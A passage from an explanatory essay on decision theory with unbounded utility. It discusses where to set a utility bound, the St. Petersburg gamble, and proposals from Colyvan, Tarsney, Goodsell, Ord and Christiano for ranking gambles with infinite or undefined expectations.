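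A bound leaves more of Yudkowsky's values intact than the slogan suggests. The bounded agent still always prefers a longer life, and it ranks certain outcomes as an unbounded agent would. It differs only in how much risk it will take for the longer life. Yudkowsky can consistently keep his own attitude to risk for gambles with finitely many outcomes. His position is harder to defend for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, where he must give up one of Christiano's conditions.

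### Where should the bound lie?

Anyone who accepts a bound also has to decide how high it should be. In the function n/(n + c), the constant c determines this. One life has a utility of about 1/c and nothing reaches 1, so the upper bound is worth about c times as much as saving one life. So far c has been 10¹⁰. Here is what changes if we raise it to 10⁵⁰:

| | c = 10¹⁰ | c = 10⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|
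| Smallest chance of a vast rescue for which the agent gives up one certain life | about 1 in 10¹⁰ | about 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| Largest relative fall in probability it accepts to save 10¹³ lives instead of 10¹² | 0.9% | 90% |
| Number of lives from which no increase makes up for a 1% fall in probability | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | 9.9 × 10⁵¹ |

The higher constant makes the agent treat trillions of lives sensibly, but it also lets a mugger with a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of telling the truth persuade the agent to sacrifice someone. The lower constant protects the agent from the mugger, but makes it value ten trillion lives little more than one trillion.

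Changing the shape of the curve cannot avoid this conflict. An agent that values each of the first L lives equally will give up one certain life for any chance above 1 in L of saving L people, because it values L lives L times as much as one. If it gives equal weight to all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, it must accept odds of nearly eight billion to one.

Nobody seems to have found a principled way to set the constant. We could ask people for the smallest chance of saving an enormous number of lives that they would accept in place of saving one life for certain, and use its reciprocal as the constant. But this would only record their attitude to long shots, which the bound was supposed to justify, and Wilkinson's examples suggest that their answers would be unreliable. Russell mentions that discounting each successive person's well-being exponentially would also give a bound,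 but then the discount rate would need a justification. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the threshold for ignoring small probabilities might be vague, because it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. The same could be true of the constant.

Averaging utility functions with different constants requires another arbitrary choice, which is how to scale them. Suppose an agent is equally confident in 10¹⁰ and 10⁵⁰. If it scales the two functions so that saving one life has the same utility in both, the average has a bound worth about 5 × 10⁴⁹ lives, which comes almost entirely from the higher constant. If it scales them so that both have an upper bound of 1, the average has a bound worth about 2 × 10¹⁰ lives, close to the lower constant.

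## How could an agent with unbounded utility still rank its options?

An agent with unbounded utility needs another way to choose when expected utilities are infinite or undefined. We can test each proposal on two gambles. Let S be the St. Petersburg gamble, which pays 2ᵏ units of utility if a coin first lands heads on flip k. Let S+1 be the same gamble with every prize raised by one unit. S+1 looks clearly better, yet both have infinite expected utility. Some proposals give different answers depending on whether the same coin flips decide both gambles or each has its own flips.

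| Proposal | One coin | Two coins | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only gambles with finite expected utility | not covered | not covered | the agent's own beliefs may not be covered |
| Also allow limits of finite gambles | equal | equal | an extra unit in every case counts for nothing |
| Average the differences (relative expectation) | S+1 better | no verdict | the choice of coin matters |
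| Require stochastic dominance | S+1 better | S+1 better | many ordinary choices stay unranked |
| Compare values under a rising cap (Goodsell) | S+1 better | S+1 better | the Countable Sure Thing Principle fails |
| Use infinite numbers (Ord) | depends on the method | depends on the method | Dominance for infinite mixtures fails |

### Leaving the gamble out

The simplest proposal is to allow only gambles whose expected utility is finite. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, pointed out in the discussion of Christiano's results that this still allows gambles with infinitely many outcomes. A gamble that gives k units of utility if a coin first lands heads on flip k has no largest prize, but its expected utility is only 2, by the same sum as for Bernoulli's logarithm.

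Any mixture of finitely many such gambles is also in the set, which is all the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires of the set. For example, a coin flip between gambles worth 2 and 10 is worth 6. Infinite mixtures can fall outside the set. S is a mixture of sure prizes with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and it falls outside, as does Christiano's gamble that is better than itself. His Dominance condition holds for the gambles in the set because the improvements add up to a finite positive total.

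Peter Wakker's 1993 extension of Savage's theory supports this approach. His condition about capping prizes extends the expected utility rule from finite gambles to all gambles with finite expected utility, such as one that follows a bell curve, even if utility is unbounded. Under this condition, if you prefer the gamble worth 2 to a sure 1.9 units, you must still prefer it when its prizes are capped at some high enough level. A cap of 5 is enough here, because the capped gamble is worth 1.9375.

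The axioms in *Utility need not be bounded* admit more gambles. They start with acts that have finitely many consequences and add others as limits, much as mathematicians define the area under a curve by starting from simple shapes. They admit S, with infinite utility, but exclude gambles whose ever larger prizes alternate between gains and losses, just as a sine wave has no total area over the whole line. S and S+1 receive the same infinite utility, so the agent is indifferent between them even when the same coin decides both. It is also indifferent between a ¾ chance and a ¼ chance of getting S+1 instead of S. The post's author accepts this, along with the failure of Savage's Sure Thing Principle for infinite gambles.

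A critic of the post compared its approach to avoiding Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting by excluding the elections that cause trouble. If a stranger claims to be God and offers one of the excluded gambles for $1,000, many people will give the claim some tiny probability. Their prospects then include the gamble even though the theory excludes it. The author replied that such offers are outside the theory's scope and that Savage's axioms exclude even more. The comparison with Savage is fair, but the theory still provides no guidance for someone with these beliefs. By de Blanc's theorem, an agent with the universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function always has such beliefs.

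Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, considers Richard Jeffrey's argument that nobody needs beliefs that give an option infinite expected utility, because no bank could pay the prizes. Goodsell answers that the chance of payment may shrink as the prize grows, but expected utility will still be infinite if it shrinks slowly enough. To rule this out when the prizes are numbers of happy lives, we would need to know something about physics that we can't learn from decision theory.

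The philosophers Frank Hong and Martin Smith argue instead that you know in advance that a coin will not land heads 100 times in a row, and that what you know has probability 1. On this view, the larger prizes have probability 0. Goodsell replies with the example of a dart thrown at a board. Either the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, which is hard to believe, or infinitely many separate regions each have a positive probability of being hit. In the second case, a gamble could give 1/p units of utility if the dart hits a region of probability p. Each region would add 1 to the gamble's expected utility, making the total infinite.

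### Averaging the differences

In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed relative expectation theory, which compares two options without calculating the expected utility of either. For each possible state of the world, we subtract one option's utility from the other's, multiply by the state's probability, and add up the results. If the same coin tosses decide both S and S+1, the difference is 1 in every state, so S+1 is better by exactly 1. When both options have finite expected utilities, the method ranks them the same way as expected utility theory.

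Comparing options state by state also lets an agent ignore a distant gamble it cannot affect, because the gamble adds the same amount to both options in each state. This does not solve the problem for an agent with the universal prior, because its choice still affects the payoff in the worlds that reward pressing one button or the other.

With two coins, a state consists of two numbers, j for the flip that ends S+1 and k for the flip that ends S. The difference is 2ʲ + 1 − 2ᵏ. The expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite, so the theory doesn't rank the two gambles. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* amends a later version of the theory. Another option is to let only the probabilities of the prizes matter, not the coins that produce them, which Goodsell calls Stochastic Equivalence. We could then treat both gambles as if one coin decided them, and S+1 would be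 better again.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that this is incompatible with another idea behind comparing differences, which is that gaining one of two equally good gambles while losing the other is neither better nor worse than no change. Russell's gambles W, X and Y show why. Let W−1 be W with one life taken off every prize. X and Y each have the same probabilities as W−1, but together they always produce as many lives as two copies of W.

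1. By Stochastic Equivalence, X, Y and W−1 are equally good. Gaining X while losing W−1 is therefore as good as nothing, and so is gaining W−1 while losing Y.
2. These two exchanges are equally good, so gaining the first while losing the second is also as good as nothing.
3. But this amounts to gaining X and Y and losing two copies of W−1, which always leaves two extra lives.

Seidenfeld and colleagues reject Stochastic Equivalence. Goodsell thinks that gives up too much and instead rejects the principle about gaining and losing, although he shows that a stronger version of that principle would unify much of decision theory. Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, builds on Colyvan's proposal while keeping Stochastic Equivalence. I side with Goodsell and Meacham because I think a ticket's value cannot depend on which fair coin decides it.

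### Stochastic dominance and an uncertain background

Stochastic dominance ranks S+1 above S without any sums. S+1 is at least as likely as S to reach any given level of utility, and more likely to reach some levels. For example, S+1 always pays at least 3, while S does so only half the time. The ranking holds whether or not the same coin tosses settle both gambles.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a general replacement for maximising expected utility. On its own, dominance does not settle most choices. For example, a 99% chance of saving a million lives does not dominate saving one life for certain, because the certain option has a higher chance of saving at least one. *Infinite Ethics 101* (Sempere, 2022) calls it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates, and recommends keeping expected values and using dominance as a backup where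 expected values fail.

Tarsney's answer is to include the agent's uncertainty about value that its choice does not affect, as Wilkinson did in his argument about the Indus Valley. The shape of this background uncertainty determines how many more options dominance can then rank.

Suppose the background follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and has a 50% chance of lying within 1,000 lives of its centre. The agent can save one life for certain or take a chance p of saving 1,000. For any total, the background is at least 638 times as likely to fall short by up to 1,000 lives, a gap that winning the gamble would close, as by up to one life, which the sure option would close. If p is above about 1 in 638, the gamble therefore dominates the sure option, because it gives a better chance of reaching any total. An agent maximising the expected number of lives saved would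 take the gamble if p were above 1 in 1,000, so the two rules nearly agree.

They differ on long shots. However many lives the gamble might save, the corresponding ratio for the least favourable total never exceeds about 1,380. Against this background, a gamble with a chance of success below about 1 in 1,380 therefore never dominates saving one life for certain. Saving the one life doesn't dominate the gamble either, so the agent may choose either. If the background is ten times as wide, the threshold falls to about 1 in 13,800.

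The heavy tails are essential. With a normal distribution, however wide, outcomes that fall short of a low enough total almost always do so by less than one life. Saving one life for certain would make up that shortfall, but a gamble that might save nobody would sometimes fail to. The certain option therefore has a better chance of reaching that total, so the gamble can't dominate it.

Every option in this example has an undefined expected utility because a Cauchy distribution has no mean, but dominance still ranks many of the options. The drawback is that an agent's obligations depend on how uncertain it is about things it cannot influence. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the agent must also accept gambles that offer a very small chance of a very large payoff.

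### Goodsell's Decision Theory Unbound

Goodsell wants a ranking that covers every pair of gambles. He begins with a conflict between Stochastic Equivalence and the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Let S be the St. Petersburg gamble, and let S′ be the same gamble on the same coin, but counting from the second flip. S and S′ have the same prizes and probabilities, so by Stochastic Equivalence they are equally good. But if you learn that S′ pays 2ⁿ, then S pays 2 if the first flip landed heads and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it landed tails, which averages 2ⁿ + 1. S is better whatever you learn about S′, so the Countable Sure Thing Principle implies that S is better even before you learn what S′ pays.

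Goodsell's theory drops that principle and keeps nearly everything else. Utility is unbounded, every assignment of outcomes to coin flips is a possible gamble, preferences are transitive, and any two gambles can be compared. Savage's original Sure Thing Principle and stochastic dominance both hold. Goodsell proves that these assumptions are consistent.

The proof caps utilities by counting every utility above t as t and every utility below −t as −t, which makes all expected values finite. One gamble is at least as good as another if its capped expected value is at least as high for every large enough t. With a cap of 1,024, S is worth 11 and S+1 about 11.998. S+1 remains higher as the cap rises, and the difference approaches 1.

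For some gambles, the capped values do not converge as the cap rises. If the prizes are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with the usual probabilities, the value keeps moving between −2/3 and −1/3, so this method cannot compare the gamble with a sure −1/2. Goodsell fills such gaps with an ultrafilter, a rule that consistently decides which infinite sets of caps count. Nobody can write down a complete rule of this kind, and different ones give different rankings. The proof therefore shows that a complete ranking is possible but does not identify which one the agent should adopt.

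Goodsell suggests adding symmetry principles. Multiplying all prizes by the same positive number should leave rankings unchanged, and reversing the prizes' signs should reverse the rankings. These principles settle the value of the alternating gamble, which pays −2 half the time and otherwise pays −2 times a fresh copy of itself. If the gamble were better than −½, then −2 times the copy would be worse than 1. The whole gamble would then be worse than a coin flip between −2 and 1, which is worth −½, contradicting the assumption. Assuming that the gamble is worse than −½ also leads to a contradiction, so it must be worth exactly −½. Goodsell shows that the symmetry principles are consistent with his theory but do not follow from it.

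The theory's axioms imply the expected utility rule only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. A gamble that pays k units if the first heads comes on flip k has an expected utility of 2. Capping its payoffs at any finite level brings that below 2, so the model above ranks the gamble below a sure 2. Goodsell thinks we should be wary of extending the rule to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, because the most natural argument for extending it relies on the principle he has dropped. Wakker's approach gives this gamble its usual value of 2 but does not cover S.

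An agent who follows Goodsell's theory is also vulnerable to Lin's money pump. Goodsell admits that violations of the Countable Sure Thing Principle are surprising, and leaves open whether to accept them or give up unbounded utility.

### Infinite numbers

Another response is to measure infinite values more finely. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses the hyperreals, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal can be represented by an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at enough positions, with "enough" defined by an ultrafilter.

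This distinguishes infinite totals that would all be equal under the usual symbol ∞. One unit of utility every year forever adds up to ω, two units a year add up to 2ω, and one unit a year with the first year missing adds up to ω − 1. Sparse streams of utility also get their own values. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation could live forever on finite energy by hibernating for exponentially longer periods. Ord puts the value of such a future at around log ω, far below that of constant flourishing.

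For a gamble, Ord multiplies each prize by its probability, adds up the results for all prizes up to n, and lets n run to ω. S is then worth log₂ ω, rounded down, and a ½ chance of S is worth half as much. The test pair exposes a problem:

| Prizes up to | Sum for S | Sum for S+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 9.998 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 9.998 |
| 1,025 | 10 | 10.999 |

Beyond the first few values of n, S+1 is ahead of S except when n is a power of two, where S has just gained a prize and S+1 has not. Some ultrafilters count the powers of two as enough positions to decide the comparison, and these give S the higher value. Ord treats a comparison as settled only if it holds for every ultrafilter, so by this method S+1 is not definitely better than S.

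Ord notices a related fault, that doubling every prize does not reliably double the gamble's value, and suggests adding up the prizes in order of rank instead. This also solves the problem with the test pair, because the prize from S+1 is one unit larger than the prize from S at every rank. S+1 is therefore better on any ultrafilter, with one coin or two.

Hyperreals do not provide a fair price for S, as Russell and Isaacs showed with Lin's priceless artwork. Ord considers denying that any sure outcome could be worth as little as log₂ ω, but sparse infinite futures seem to have such values. His best guess is that we should abandon the principle that a gamble cannot be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

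Christiano argues that infinite numbers leave his contradictions in place and make a consistent ranking even harder, because they add more gambles to rank. His first proof replaces every part of a gamble with something better and ends with the original probabilities. If a gamble's value depends only on those probabilities, the value has not changed, whatever kind of number is used to express it. Ord's method therefore has to violate Dominance for infinite mixtures. A supporter of hyperreal utilities in the discussion agreed with Christiano, and recommended hyperreals for comparing infinite universes but not necessarily for comparing gambles over universes.

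### Giving up preferences over gambles

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility. For someone who will not, he suggests the more drastic step of no longer defining preferences over probability distributions. People choose between uncertain states of affairs, never between bare lists of outcomes and probabilities, so a theory could start from preferences about those states.

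Such a theory would not have to treat S and S′ as the same gamble, since they depend on different flips. That removes one step from Goodsell's conflict, but the Countable Sure Thing Principle remains, since Savage-style theories can state it without mentioning probabilities. Christiano says only that whatever replaced probability distributions would be a totally different way of understanding preferences. One reader said they would be shocked if any such replacement proved satisfactory. Soares was more relaxed about lacking a general ranking, because he felt able to keep using probabilities and utilities for everyday decisions after dividing the world into a small number of possibilities.
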